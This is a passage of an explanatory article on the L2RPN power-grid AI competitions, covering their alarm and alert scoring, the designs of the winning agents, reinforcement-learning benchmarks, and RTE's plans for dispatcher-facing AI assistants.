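| Maze-RL | 46.81 | 54.18 | 29.61 |
| IndigoSix | 33.75 | 45.57 | 6.17 |
| lujixiang | 27.90 | 42.21 | −5.50 |

The two best agents, Xd_silly and SupremaciaChina, each survived 16 of the 24 test weeks, and seven of their eight failures were in the same weeks. Xd_silly gave a valid alarm in five of its failures and SupremaciaChina in four.

The table is weak evidence for Marot and colleagues' conclusion that teams had enough incentive to work on their alarms, because ranking the five teams by operating score alone gives the same order. The alarm and operating scores also overlap by design, since an agent earns 100 alarm points for every week it survives. Sixteen such weeks add 66.7 points to the average, which is more than either agent's final alarm score, so both agents lost points overall on the weeks they failed.

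Still, the valid alarms were not due to luck. Xd_silly sent about 0.63 alarms a day. If it had sent them at random times, an alarm would have fallen in the scoring window before only about 2% of its failures.

But most of Xd_silly's alarms did not come before a blackout. At that rate it must have sent about 80 over the roughly 130 days it ran the grid. The budget allows no more than three alarms in any one hour, so at most 24 of them could have come within an hour of one of its eight blackouts. By the same reasoning, SupremaciaChina sent a little over 100, of which at most 24 came within an hour of a blackout. Some of the others probably marked real danger that the agent then escaped, but a dispatcher could still have spent half an hour studying each one for nothing.

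### How the agents decided to raise an alarm

Neither team wrote a paper, according to van der Sar and colleagues. The descriptions here come from the organisers and from van der Sar and colleagues' survey. RTE's list of past entries, *External Contributions* in L2RPN Baselines, links to both teams' code.

Xd_silly used a neural network to predict how an action would change the spare capacity on each line. It used these fast predictions to search through sequences of up to four actions, and ran the most promising ones in the simulator. If topology actions didn't work, it tried redispatch, and if a blackout was imminent, it considered disconnecting lines. It raised an alarm only when a line was already overloaded and it had found no sequence that would relieve the overload. It did not repeat an alarm within three steps.

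Because of the search, the agent didn't raise an alarm for an overload it expected to fix in a few moves. But the search covered only four steps, or 20 minutes, well short of the 35 minutes the organisers wanted. The agent also made no explicit allowance for uncertainty over those steps, so an unexpected line outage could ruin a plan that had looked sound.

SupremaciaChina was simpler. When the grid was in danger, it simulated every action on a fixed list and chose the one that minimized the highest loading on any line. Marot and colleagues write that both agents reused the actions of Baidu's 2020 winner, but van der Sar and colleagues trace SupremaciaChina's list to the 208 actions of Huawei's runner-up. The agent decided when to send alarms partly by rules, which checked for overloads and missing lines and required at least five steps between alarms. A trained model also estimated how appropriate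 an alarm would be, and the agent could send one when the estimate passed 70%. On validation scenarios, adding this model to the rules improved the alarm score by a few points.

SupremaciaChina did not plan ahead and reacted to almost every overload, so its alarm budget often ran low. It spent 10% of the time with less than one point left, too little to raise an alarm, compared with 1.5% for Xd_silly.

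Maze-RL, which placed third, used a tree search like that of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. Because this search already explores future states, the team also used it to spot critical situations early. Maze-RL's alarm score was still slightly below SupremaciaChina's.

### One week in January

Scenario jan28_1 shows how the budget and the choice of actions interact. Near the start of the week, SupremaciaChina sent two alarms and Xd_silly sent one.

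In the early evening of 6 January, both agents got into difficulty. SupremaciaChina raised an alarm at step 775 of 2,016 and then had no budget for another. It made a long series of changes that left six substations out of their usual arrangement. These moves looked aimless to the organisers, as one might expect from an agent that always picks the best immediate action. The grid blacked out at step 790, 75 minutes after the alarm. The alarm had come too early to count, so SupremaciaChina scored −200.

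Xd_silly got through the same evening with a sequence of four actions and kept the grid running for four more days. It failed at step 1,997, 95 minutes before the end of the week. By then it had saved enough budget to send an alarm 20 minutes before the blackout, and it scored 42.7 points.

Marot and colleagues call this good behaviour, because the alarm would have prompted a dispatcher to take over in time. That may be too generous, since twenty minutes is little more than half the time they considered ideal for a proper study, and the score of 42.7 suggests that the alarm didn't point clearly to the right area either.

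### Recalculating the alarm scores

Marot and colleagues printed the timing and score of each agent's best alarm in every week that either agent failed. Here are their figures, with steps before the blackout converted to minutes:

| Scenario | Xd_silly: blackout at step | Alarm sent before | Score | SupremaciaChina: blackout at step | Alarm sent before | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dec12_1 | 66 | 10 min | −200 | 66 | 10 min | −200 |
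| dec12_2 | 710 | 45 min | 56 | 709 | 40 min | 64 |
| feb40_1 | 22 | 10 min | −200 | 23 | 15 min | 24 |
| jan28_1 | 1,997 | 20 min | 42.7 | 790 | 75 min | −200 |
| jan28_2 | 678 | 35 min | 66.7 | 668 | 45 min | 56 |
| jun01_1 | 953 | 35 min | 100 | survived | – | – |
| mar07_1 | survived | – | – | 1,700 | 10 min | −200 |
| nov34_1 | 1,282 | 40 min | 64 | 1,267 | 10 min | −200 |
| nov34_2 | 163 | 10 min | −200 | 1,656 | 20 min | 42.7 |

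The positive scores don't fit the formula in the paper. For example, Xd_silly's alarm in jan28_1 came 20 minutes before the blackout. The formula gives 100 × (1 − 15/25) = 40 points for the right area and about 27 for a wrong one, but the printed score is 42.7.

A slightly different formula fits all nine valid alarms. Let *d* be the number of five-minute steps between the alarm and the ideal moment, which is seven steps before the blackout. Then

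score = 100 × (1 − (*d*/5)²) × *F*

where *F* is 1 for the right area and 2/3 otherwise. This recalculation is this reference's own and does not appear in the paper.

| Alarm sent before | *d* | Paper's formula: right / wrong area | Squared formula: right / wrong area | Printed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 min | 2 | 60 / 40 | 84 / 56 | 56, 56 |
| 40 min | 1 | 80 / 53.3 | 96 / 64 | 64, 64 |
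| 35 min | 0 | 100 / 66.7 | 100 / 66.7 | 66.7, 100 |
| 20 min | 3 | 40 / 26.7 | 64 / 42.7 | 42.7, 42.7 |
| 15 min | 4 | 20 / 13.3 | 36 / 24 | 24 |

The published code supports the squared version, since the general alarm reward in Grid2Op computes exactly 1 − (*d*/window)². That reward halves the score for a wrong area, but the competition had its own scoring class and multiplied the score by 2/3. This factor matches both the paper's 0.67 and the printed scores. The table gives 56 points for an alarm 45 minutes ahead, where a factor of one half would give 42.

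On this reading, only one of the nine valid alarms, Xd_silly's in jun01_1, earned full marks for its area. The other eight got the reduced score. Under the general Grid2Op code, an alarm for more than one area gets no bonus, so some of the eight may have included the right area along with others. Either way, a dispatcher would not have known from them where to look. If the trouble was equally likely to begin in each of the three areas, an agent that picked one at random should have been right about three times in nine. Nine alarms are too few to show that the agents did worse than chance, but they provide no evidence of skill at locating the problem. Marot and colleagues also describe the agents as not selective enough about the area, but give no count.

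The recalculation doesn't fully explain the difference between the table and the leaderboard. Adding 100 points for each surviving week to the table's scores gives average alarm scores of 55.4 and 41.1, but the leaderboard lists 51.94 and 31.17. The table may come from a separate run.

### Ten minutes is too late

Six of the seven invalid alarms came exactly 10 minutes before the blackout, probably because both agents relied heavily on existing overloads to decide when to send an alarm. Grid2Op disconnects an overloaded line after two or three steps. If that disconnection brings down the grid, an alarm sent when the overload appears will be a few minutes too late. According to Marot and colleagues, the late alarms often followed an attack on one of the high-voltage lines.

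The steps in the table imply that both agents raised their alarm at step 20 in the week labelled feb40_1. Xd_silly's grid failed at step 22 and SupremaciaChina's at step 23, so Xd_silly got −200 and SupremaciaChina got 24. The 224-point difference came entirely from SupremaciaChina's grid lasting five minutes longer.

Even the well-timed alarms are doubtful evidence of foresight. In the weeks dec12_2 and jan28_2, which account for four of the nine valid alarms, both agents sent their last alarm between 35 and 45 minutes before the blackout. Marot and colleagues first read this as a sign of good planning, but then point out that both agents had run out of budget and would probably have sent another alarm later if they could have.

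### Why a better agent is harder to predict

The organisers also tested whether simple rules could produce good alarms. They wrote two sets of rules and attached each to two agents, one that did nothing and an expert system that ran many simulations to find remedies. The tests used 24 month-long scenarios. Neither agent completed any of them, at least with the first set of rules, so each had 24 failures to warn about.

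The first set raised an alarm whenever a line was out of service and another was overloaded. The second set also simulated the loss of each line the opponent could attack, and raised an alarm if the predicted overload passed a threshold and there had been no recent alarm.

| Alarm rules | Valid alarms with the do-nothing agent | Valid alarms with the expert agent |
|---|---|---|
| Missing line and an overload | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
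| The same, plus simulated line losses | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

The agent with the best record for warning of its failures took no actions on the grid. Its failures are easy to predict because nothing interrupts them. When one line goes out and another overloads, the overload leads to a blackout unless consumption happens to fall, so an overload is a nearly reliable sign of a coming blackout.

The expert agent often fixes the problem when the same symptom appears. The rules don't account for what the agent can fix, so they raise an alarm anyway and use up budget that takes 16 hours to recover. When the agent later meets a problem it can't solve, it may not have enough budget left to raise an alarm. The agent also handles the simple overloads, so its remaining failures come from complicated sequences and sudden collapses after an attack. Predicting those failures requires anticipating where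 the agent's search for remedies will fail.

An agent that foresees a blackout 35 minutes ahead will try to prevent it. The remaining failures are those it foresaw but had no means to prevent, and those it didn't foresee. Alarms can help with the first kind, for instance when a dispatcher has tools that the agent lacks. But as agents get better at acting on what they foresee, more of their remaining failures may be ones they didn't foresee and so couldn't warn about.

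Simulating line losses partly gets around this, because it doesn't require predicting the opponent's next move. An alarm based on it means the grid could not withstand the loss of a certain line, which is close to what dispatchers already check under N-1. Such a warning can be correct even if the line never fails, but under the 2021 scoring it would have earned no credit unless a blackout followed within the hour. By 2023 RTE had introduced alerts that Grid2Op scores separately for each attack.

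### The organisers' verdict

Marot and colleagues gave the two leading agents good marks for reliability, since they ran the grid well and often raised an alarm before failing. They rated the agents weak on credibility, because the alarms were not selective enough in time and area, and limited on intimacy, because the agents took too little account of the budget. They concluded that the agents "cannot yet be considered trustworthy enough". They suspected that rules would not be enough and recommended training agents to predict when an alarm is needed.

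A budget formula stood in for the operator, so no dispatcher read the alarms, took over the grid or lost patience with the agent. After an alarm, the agent stayed in charge and the simulation continued until the grid recovered or failed. The competition therefore could not show whether 35 minutes is enough for a person to find a remedy that the agent has missed, or whether knowing the area helps.

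It also left open what people would do when there was no alarm. The organisers hoped that alarms would free dispatchers from constant supervision, so dispatchers would come to treat silence as a sign that all is well. With these agents that would be dangerous over-reliance. Xd_silly gave no valid alarm in three of its eight failures, and SupremaciaChina gave none in four of its eight. In six of those seven cases an alarm did come, but with only ten minutes left.

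## The 2022 and 2023 competitions and the benchmarks built on them

In slides from April 2022, Marot described the agents from earlier competitions as "still far from a near perfect autonomous-only agent". The competition later that year used a harder grid and dropped the alarms. In 2023 RTE brought warnings back in a new form that a dispatcher could check more easily.

### A carbon-neutral grid

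In the 2022 competition, agents had to run a grid like the one France might have in 2050. RTE had published scenarios for reaching carbon neutrality by then, and Serré and colleagues generated production figures to match, with fossil fuels supplying less than 3% of the electricity. Wind and solar supplied about 40%, according to van der Sar and colleagues.

The grid had 118 substations, as in the 2020 adaptability track, plus seven batteries. Agents could charge and discharge the batteries and curtail wind and solar plants (order them to produce less than the weather allows). An agent now had 69 continuous settings, for which it had to choose an amount, in addition to more than 70,000 topology actions.

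Scoring worked much as in the later 2020 competition, with doing nothing at 0, but the costs now included the use of batteries.

Serré and colleagues offered entrants a baseline agent trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that most later agents also use. PPO is an actor-critic method that limits how far one update can move the policy. It maximises the average of

min( *q* *Â*, clip(*q*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *Â* )

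where *Â* estimates how much better an action turned out than the critic expected, and *q* is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function keeps *q* between the two bounds. With ε = 0.2, training gains nothing from making a good action more than 20% likelier in one update.

The baseline used only batteries, curtailment and line reconnections, and scored 26.80 on the test weeks. It did best when the neural network acted only once a line reached 99% of its limit. The researchers also capped the size of the neural network's actions, because it tended to change many plants at once, which often broke a constraint and ended the game.

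### Two of the top three used no learning

The Maze-RL team placed third in 2021 and won in 2022 with an AlphaZero-style agent. RTE's Apogee project also names the agent as the winner in its list of papers. The team cut the number of topology actions to 2,000 and added a controller for redispatch. When neither a topology action nor redispatch was enough alone, the agent searched for a redispatch to combine with each of its five best candidate topology actions.

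Alibaba came second with a brute-force search through 314 topology actions and a numerical optimiser for redispatch. Van der Sar and colleagues report that its team had also tried learning agents but could not get better results from them. The Honda Research Institute came third with an agent that used redispatch and 1,000 randomly selected line-switching actions but never regrouped a substation. The agent simulated the switching actions and took the one that reduced the highest line loading the most.

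A dispatcher could understand the Honda agent without having a neural network explained, because the agent always chooses the action on its list that gave the lowest peak loading in the simulation. This is easy to verify, but it does not account for the next few hours or the loss of another line.

### Two competitions in 2023

Delft University of Technology ran one edition for students and researchers in the Netherlands, with a first prize of €1,500, according to TU Delft's *Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competition* (2023). The Paris region launched the other with RTE in May, with a grand prize of up to €500,000, according to Jumelages-Partenariats' *France/Ile-de-France Region and RTE launch the "IA Challenge for Energy Transition"* (2023).

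The Paris Region competition kept the 118-substation grid but used the energy mix that France might have in 2035. RTE's *Available environments*, a page of the Grid2Op documentation, lists three changes to the rules:

- The opponent could cut three lines at once, one in each of three areas. It chose from 22 lines.
- The agent could regroup one substation and switch one line in each area at every step.
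- The agent could simulate up to 12 steps ahead, or one hour, where earlier agents could look only one step ahead.

The second change made the search far larger. There are about 75,000 possible regroupings. If these were spread evenly over the three areas, an agent acting in all three at once would have 25,000³, or about 16 trillion, combinations.

### From alarms to alerts

Agents also had to send alerts. An alert names a line and means that the agent does not expect to keep the grid running if that line is lost. Because an alert is conditional, the agent no longer has to guess what the opponent will do next, as it did with the 2021 alarms.

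| | 2021 alarm | 2023 alert |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The agent may soon fail | The agent may fail if this line is lost |
| Location | One or more of three areas | One or more of 22 lines |
| Occasion for scoring | A blackout | An attack on a line |
| Limit on use | Attention budget | No budget in the standard reward |

The standard alert reward in Grid2Op checks what happens in the hour after each attack:

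| | Agent had sent an alert for the line | Agent had not |
|---|---|---|
| Grid survives the hour | −1 | +1 |
| Grid blacks out | +2 | −10 |

If the opponent cuts several lines at once, the reward is the average over those lines. The competition used its own scoring class, so its exact figures may have differed.

These numbers determine how sure an agent should be before it sends an alert. Let *p* be the chance that losing the line leads to a blackout within the hour. An alert then earns 2*p* − (1 − *p*) on average, and no alert earns −10*p* + (1 − *p*). The alert is the better choice when

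3*p* − 1 > 1 − 11*p*, or *p* > 1/7.

An agent that maximizes this reward therefore sends an alert whenever the risk of failure is above 14%. At a 14% risk, it would survive six of every seven attacks on lines it had warned about. That much caution may be sensible for a power grid, but a dispatcher who reads each alert as a prediction of failure will soon decide that the agent is usually wrong.

Alerts for lines that the opponent does not attack also have no effect on the reward. An agent could keep eight alerts on the screen continuously without penalty. The reward has no equivalent of the 2021 attention budget to discourage this.

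In other respects, alerts suit a control room much better than alarms, because a dispatcher can simulate the loss of the named line, as in N-1 analysis, and see what overloads. A sample agent that RTE (2023) distributed with Grid2Op similarly simulates the loss of each attackable line and sends alerts for the worst cases.

The absence of an alert is harder to interpret, because it may mean either that losing the line would do no harm or that it would cause an overload the agent expects to fix. That fix depends on the agent acting within minutes. If a dispatcher has to approve each step, or rejects one, a grid with no alerts may still be in danger.

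### What the alerts did to the ranking

The scoring code from RTE (2023) combines three scores:

total = 0.6 × operating score + 0.25 × alert score + 0.15 × renewables score

The renewables score falls as the agent curtails more wind and solar power. These weights reproduce the totals in *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by Artelys, a company that entered the competition. The last column below leaves out the alerts and rescales the rest.

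| Entry | Total | Operating | Renewables | Alerts | Total without alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 64.96 | 61.52 | 85.1 | 61.13 | 66.2 |
| Second | 64.11 | 61.93 | 98.1 | 48.97 | 69.2 |
| Third | 60.82 | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 | 65.6 |

Artelys took first place because of its alerts. It ran the grid about as well as the second entry and curtailed more renewable power, but its alert score was 12 points higher. Since the two operating scores are so close, most of that gap probably came from better warnings and not from fewer blackouts. The alert score combines timely warnings, missed failures and unnecessary alerts, so a score of 61 does not mean that 61% of the alerts were right.

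Sources disagree about who won. Artelys writes that its agent came first on the private leaderboard at the end of the competition. Van der Sar and colleagues rank it second, behind an agent by Sintes and Dang, but they list both under the Delft edition, apparently by mistake. The prize may have depended on more than the leaderboard, which would explain the two rankings. The two agents were similar, since both built on Lehna and colleagues' extended version of the design that Huawei's team had used in 2020, and both used the same type of optimiser for redispatch.

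A separate track tested whether agents could cope with a more realistic simulator than the one they had trained on. The Artelys agent's score, without alerts, fell from 66.24 to 61.74. Retraining on a few scenarios raised it to 63.29, recovering about a third of the loss.

### How the Artelys agent chooses an action

Artelys divides the work among four components and calls each of them an agent. At every five-minute step they work as follows:

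1. A rule checks whether any line is close to its limit, now or in the forecast. Van der Sar and colleagues give the threshold as 98%. Below it, the agent leaves the grid alone or starts undoing earlier changes (step 4).
2. If a line is too heavily loaded, a neural network proposes topology actions from a reduced list.
3. If topology actions aren't enough, an optimiser calculates a redispatch, with curtailment if necessary. It first tries the grid as it stands. If that fails, it tries again with each of the network's best topology proposals and keeps the best combination.
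4. Another component looks for earlier changes that the agent can now undo, such as a split substation that could go back to normal. In quiet periods it does this by itself. During congestion it adds such a reversal to the remedy if the two work well together.

The agent simulates its actions before it carries them out.

Training affects only the network in step 2. Artelys followed the same stages as Huawei's team in 2020, first shortening the action list, then using imitation learning, and finally reinforcement learning, for which Artelys used PPO.

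The optimiser in step 3 involves no learning. In simplified form, it solves this problem:

minimise Σ *c*ᵍ |Δᵍ| subject to Σ Δᵍ = 0 and |*f*ˡ + Σ *s*ˡᵍ Δᵍ| ≤ limitˡ

Here Δᵍ is the change in output at plant *g*, *c*ᵍ is its cost per megawatt, *f*ˡ is the present flow on line *l*, and *s*ˡᵍ is how much that flow changes for each extra megawatt from the plant. The first condition keeps production equal to consumption, and the second keeps every line within its limit. The problem is convex, so a solver can reliably find the cheapest answer. Artelys also includes carbon emissions in what it minimises.

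So the learned part produces a shortlist, and rules, simulation and optimisation do the rest. Artelys gives no score for the agent without its network, which would directly measure what learning contributes. Alibaba's second place in 2022 suggests that a well-chosen list and an optimiser can perform well without learning.

### Is a hybrid easier to follow?

Parts of a proposal can be explained. A dispatcher could see which line triggered it and how heavily each line would be loaded afterwards. The redispatch comes with something close to a real explanation. In the worked example with two lines, each 1 MW reduction at the substation takes 0.5 MW off line 1, so lowering that line from 80 MW to 70 MW requires a 20 MW reduction. A dispatcher can check this arithmetic and ask what would change if the limit were 75 MW.

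The neural network's contribution is harder to examine. The simulation shows that a proposed regrouping works, but not whether the shortlist omitted a better one, or whether the list had already excluded it before training.

Combining the components also makes the proposals longer. A single proposal may regroup a substation in the first area, return another to normal in the second and change the output of several plants. Returning the second substation to normal may have nothing to do with the congestion that prompted the proposal. A dispatcher would want to see each part separately, with its purpose, and might want to accept only some of them. The simulated result would no longer apply in that case, because the agent tested all the parts together.

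Artelys considers the interface between agent and operator "probably the most crucial" problem left to solve before real use. The competition score measures only what happens when the agent carries out its own actions, not whether people can follow them.

### What learning can do without the extras

Competition entries mix so many techniques that it is hard to tell which of them work. Benchmarks therefore run standard learning methods under fixed conditions. RL2Grid (2025) did this for single agents. *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to teams of agents that each control one part of the grid, on grids of 14, 36 and 118 substations. RTE researchers took part in the work.

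The benchmark measures average survival, the share of an episode for which the grid keeps running. Episodes last four weeks on the 14-substation grid and one week on the largest. These are the results on two years of test data:

| Method | 14 substations, topology actions | 118 substations, redispatch and curtailment |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 18% | 29% |
| Reconnect lines only | – | 34% |
| PPO, one agent for the whole grid | 38% | 67% |
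| MAPPO, a team trained with PPO | 79% | 58% |
| Other team method | 4% (QPLEX) | 25% (MASAC) |

The table has no column for topology actions on 118 substations because the best team method failed there. Marchesini and colleagues report that the single agent in RL2Grid also failed there, and they give several reasons. Useful sequences of moves are very rare among tens of thousands of options, so an agent that explores at random seldom finds one. An action that relieves lines in one area often overloads distant ones. Penalties arrive late, which makes it hard to learn which action caused them. An early mistake can also put the grid beyond recovery.

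Safety constraints worsened the results. On the small grid, when the researchers trained the team to limit supply failures and grid separations as well as to earn reward, its survival fell from 79% to 19%. When they constrained overloads instead, it fell to 4%. The rule of acting only when a line is near its limit, which nearly every competition entry uses, also hurt the teams on topology tasks because it left them too few chances to practise coordinated moves.

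Agents that add the techniques used in competition entries do better on the large grid. *Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory* describes a later version of a 2023 entry that combines imitation learning, an optimiser and about 70 simulations per step. It completed 150 of 208 weeks and lasted 84% of the time on average. It completed only 135 weeks when it chose actions for its three areas independently. The test weeks differ from those in the benchmark, so the 84% is only roughly comparable with PPO's 67%.

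Van der Sar and colleagues also report progress on the 2022 grid, where an agent by Lehna and colleagues raised its average survival from 1,160 steps to 1,436, out of 2,016 in a week. It did so by aiming for complete topologies that had proved robust and working towards them over several moves. Having such a target, which Baidu's 2020 agent lacked, might also help a dispatcher, who could judge the intended arrangement before approving the first move.

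### How often a proposal would be bad

No benchmark reports this directly, because benchmarks count blackouts and not bad actions.

The later 2023 agent failed in 58 of 208 weeks, or 28%. It ran the grid for about 350,000 steps and averaged one blackout every three weeks of operation. A real grid would have fewer blackouts, since no opponent deliberately cuts its lines and its dispatchers have tools that the agents lack.

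Converting this into a share of the agent's proposals requires knowing how many it made. The 2020 robustness track has these counts, but for older agents. Baidu's agent made 299 regroupings over 24 weeks and failed in at least nine of them. If exactly one bad regrouping caused each of nine failures, 3% of its regroupings were bad. The same calculation for Huawei's agent, which made 173 regroupings, gives 5%. The true figures could be lower, because some of those weeks were nearly impossible, or higher, because many poor actions do no visible harm.

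A reasonable guess is therefore that a few in every hundred proposed actions would lead to a blackout. The share that would break N-1 could be far higher, because the competition scores seldom penalise such actions and Marchesini and colleagues list explicit N-1 security among the features their benchmark still lacks.

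## From agent to assistant: RTE's design and the AI4REALNET project

A competition agent that proposes a few harmful actions in every hundred could still be useful if a dispatcher reliably stopped them. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) described how dispatchers and an assistant might work together at RTE. They ruled out a fully autonomous grid because running a grid takes coordination, explanation and accountability, which they believed only people could provide for now. The paper presents a design and reports no tests with dispatchers.

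### Why more screens and alarms don't scale

RTE's dispatchers get forecasts in five-minute steps for the next few hours. When they expect a problem, they usually test a possible remedy by entering it into a simulation tool by hand. The information they need is spread over dozens of screens, because control rooms have added another application for each new need.

Marot and colleagues call this approach "supervise everything". Each application shows its own data and alarms, and the dispatcher has to work out which belong together and which matter most. They think this is manageable with up to about ten applications. But they expect the volume of data to grow by a factor of 100 to 1,000 as the grid becomes less predictable, while a person can still concentrate on only one task at a time and keep a few pieces of information in mind.

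More alarms would also do little to help dispatchers choose a remedy, the hardest part of the job. Existing tools assess one moment at a time, so dispatchers have to judge for themselves how an action will affect the rest of the day. RTE's researchers wanted dispatchers to at least double their use of the grid's flexibility, hoping to limit the rise in operating costs to a few per cent when costs might otherwise double.

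### Hypervision

Their answer is hypervision, a single interface that groups information by task instead of by application. A task is a problem that someone has to solve by a certain time. For the overloaded line 1 in the earlier worked example, it might contain:

- the problem (80 MW on a line rated for 70 MW), its priority and the time left
- the background, such as a line out for maintenance nearby, and the names of the people involved
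- the available actions, with the expected effect of each
- the dispatcher's decision, once there is one

Most tasks should come from forecasts, so that dispatchers can prepare them in advance. A dispatcher can pause a task or pass it to a colleague. Dispatchers can also add their own tasks and change the order of priority, which Marot and colleagues consider important for correcting any bias in the automatic ranking.

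That safeguard is limited because dispatchers can only add problems they know about. An alarm that looks unimportant is easy to overlook on a wall of screens, but it is still there. If hypervision software fails to turn it into a task, the dispatcher may never see it. An empty task list could then be as misleading as a missing alarm was in the 2021 competition.

Marot and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of setting priorities with a dispatcher who starts work at 7:00 and sees two forecast problems. An incident in area 1 at around 9:00 would overload some lines, but three actions could correct the overloads afterwards. An incident in area 2 at around 8:30 has only one remedy, which must be in place beforehand. That remedy takes so long to prepare that the dispatcher has only a couple of minutes to decide.

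Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, give a name to the end of this window:

last time to decide = deadline − lead time of the action

If the remedy in area 2 takes 88 minutes, the dispatcher must start it by 7:02. A switching action that takes five minutes could wait until 8:25. The most urgent task is therefore not always the one with the earliest or largest overload.

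In area 1, waiting is best, because the predicted problem has disappeared by 8:00. The forecast for area 2 may be just as unreliable, but the dispatcher has to decide before finding out. An assistant that recommends the preventive action at 7:00 leaves the dispatcher two minutes to check it, however quickly it produced the recommendation.

### Information in both directions

The second half of the design is bidirectional interaction. Either side can start an exchange, and each is supposed to learn from the other.

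The assistant provides warnings, proposals and the likely reasons for any uncertainty, such as missing data or a poor weather forecast. If it can't tell what the dispatcher wants, it asks. In tense situations it should interrupt less, keep messages short and be easy to dismiss. After an action, it reports how the grid developed. Marot and colleagues write that control rooms monitor the consequences of actions poorly, so dispatchers miss feedback they could learn from.

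The dispatcher, in turn, gives the assistant goals, corrections and facts that the software lacks. If a dispatcher says that a line will be under maintenance until Thursday, for example, the assistant should remember it. It should also adapt to each dispatcher's style, since some run many simulations and others rely more on experience.

In RTE's design, the AI can learn what to recommend from a record of past decisions. This could go wrong if dispatchers accept its advice too easily. If a tired dispatcher approves a poor regrouping without checking it, the approval may be recorded as an expert's choice. Marot and colleagues ask for properly labelled data and quality checks, but an approval alone doesn't show whether anyone examined the proposal.

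Their account of how people think gives more reason for concern. They borrow psychology's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate reasoning. They argue that today's AI resembles intuition, so it should offer quick proposals and leave the dispatcher's reasoning in charge. But they also write that reasoning usually "lazily accepts" what intuition proposes, and that experts can become overconfident and overlook unusual information. If dispatchers treat the assistant like a second intuition, they will probably approve most of its proposals without much thought.

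Marot and colleagues count over-reliance and deskilling (the gradual loss of expertise) among the most damaging risks for a control room, and they recommend regular training and solving some problems by hand. They also suggest introducing the assistant on routine, time-consuming tasks, where trust should be easier to build. That seems sensible for a first trial, but dispatchers would then judge the assistant by the cases where it is most likely to be right.

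There was no standard way to test such an assistant. The researchers suggested measuring how well people perform the task, what they learn from it and how usable they find the software. They added that the same evaluation could address biases, over-reliance and deskilling, but did not propose a specific test, such as one with deliberately planted errors.

### A competition winner behind an interface

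In 2023 enliteAI, the Austrian company behind the agent that won the 2022 competition, turned that agent into an assistant. Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, describe a prototype that runs on a simulated grid in Grid2Op. It works as follows:

1. A monitoring program watches the grid for unexpected events and for lines that are likely to exceed their limits.
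2. When it finds a problem, the agent searches for single actions or sequences that would solve it.
3. The interface shows the dispatcher a ranked list of the best candidates. The ranking can take N-1 security into account as well as the relief of the overload.
4. The dispatcher tests candidates in a power-flow simulation and compares the results.
5. The dispatcher confirms one of them, and the software carries it out.
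6. The monitoring program receives the new state of the grid, and the cycle starts again.

The prototype produces its recommendations in less than three seconds. The researchers put the time available for a remedy at between a few minutes and several hours, so nearly all of it remains for steps 4 and 5, the steps that depend on a person. Fuxjäger and colleagues report no test of these steps with dispatchers.

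They did run the agent by itself as a day-ahead planner, a setting in which people would have much longer to review its proposals. A setting called α lets the user choose between redispatch (α = 0) and topology actions (α = 1). The researchers compared five values on 246 simulated days with congestion:

| Setting | Congestion remaining | Switching operations | Redispatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 100% | 0% | 0% |
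| α = 0 | 0.68% | 0% | 100% |
| α = 0.25 | 0.48% | 2.82% | 95.71% |
| α = 0.5 | 0.39% | 56.59% | 20.38% |
| α = 0.75 | 0.37% | 84.61% | 3.35% |
| α = 1 | 5.20% | 100% | 0% |

The first column of figures is relative to doing nothing, the second to the topology-only plan and the third to the redispatch-only plan. All three mixed settings left less congestion than either pure strategy. On one difficult summer day, the plan with α = 0.5 needed about 60% less redispatch than the redispatch-only plan and about 80% fewer switching operations than the topology-only plan.

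α looks like an easy way for a dispatcher to steer the agent, but its effect is very uneven. Moving it from 0 to 0.25 hardly changes the plan, whereas moving it from 0.25 to 0.5 removes more than three quarters of the redispatch. A dispatcher would need some practice to predict what a given setting does. It may be easier to generate several plans and compare them, which is also how the researchers suggest using the setting.

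### When the forecast is wrong

Fuxjäger and colleagues also tested what happens to a plan when wind power differs from the forecast. They reran topology-only plans with wind power 10% lower, with wind power 10% higher, and with two regional imbalances, in which one half of the grid had 25% more and the other half 25% less.

More than 75% of the actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing. A small share did much worse than doing nothing, and the researchers describe the resulting overloads as "potentially disastrous". A few actions had failed even with the original forecast, but many more failed with the altered wind, often by a larger margin. The real agent could have added redispatch, which might have prevented some of these failures.

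To catch such actions, a dispatcher would have to simulate them with other forecasts. Five candidates and four alternative forecasts would require 20 more simulations, which is easy for software but hardly practical by hand during an emergency. Fuxjäger and colleagues were considering adding such a check to the assistant. Without it, asking the dispatcher to evaluate the candidates provides much less protection than it seems to.

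### InteractiveAI and the workshops behind it

RTE had meanwhile joined a project to build an interface that could work with different agents. The French research institute IRT SystemX (2020) announced the four-year Cockpit and Bidirectional Assistant (CAB) project with the aircraft maker Dassault Aviation, the telecoms company Orange, the railway company SNCF and RTE. The project's product is an open-source platform called InteractiveAI. For the grid, IRT SystemX planned an assistant that would adapt to a dispatcher's expertise and to how critical the situation was.

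*Combining User Centered Design and System Engineering* (Amokrane-Ferka, Rousseaux and colleagues, 2024) explains how the partners designed it. They first studied the work in each of the four fields by observing and interviewing practitioners or experts. In later workshops, they showed practitioners scenarios, then a rough screen layout, and finally an interactive mock-up. The practitioners approved some ideas and corrected others.

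The partners defined twelve scenarios but developed only one at this stage, the handling of a single event. In RTE's version, a line is heading for an overload and the assistant offers solutions. The dispatcher can compare them, apply one or propose another.

In this design, the assistant offers recommendations only when the dispatcher asks for them, whereas the enliteAI prototype starts searching as soon as it detects a problem. Waiting for a request gives dispatchers time to form their own view first, which may reduce anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first option they see. But a dispatcher who doesn't realise that help is needed won't ask for it. Neither team has published a comparison of the two approaches.

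The workshops could show whether dispatchers found the features relevant and the layout clear, but not whether they can judge a recommendation under pressure. Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues named evaluating the final prototype with its users as the next step.

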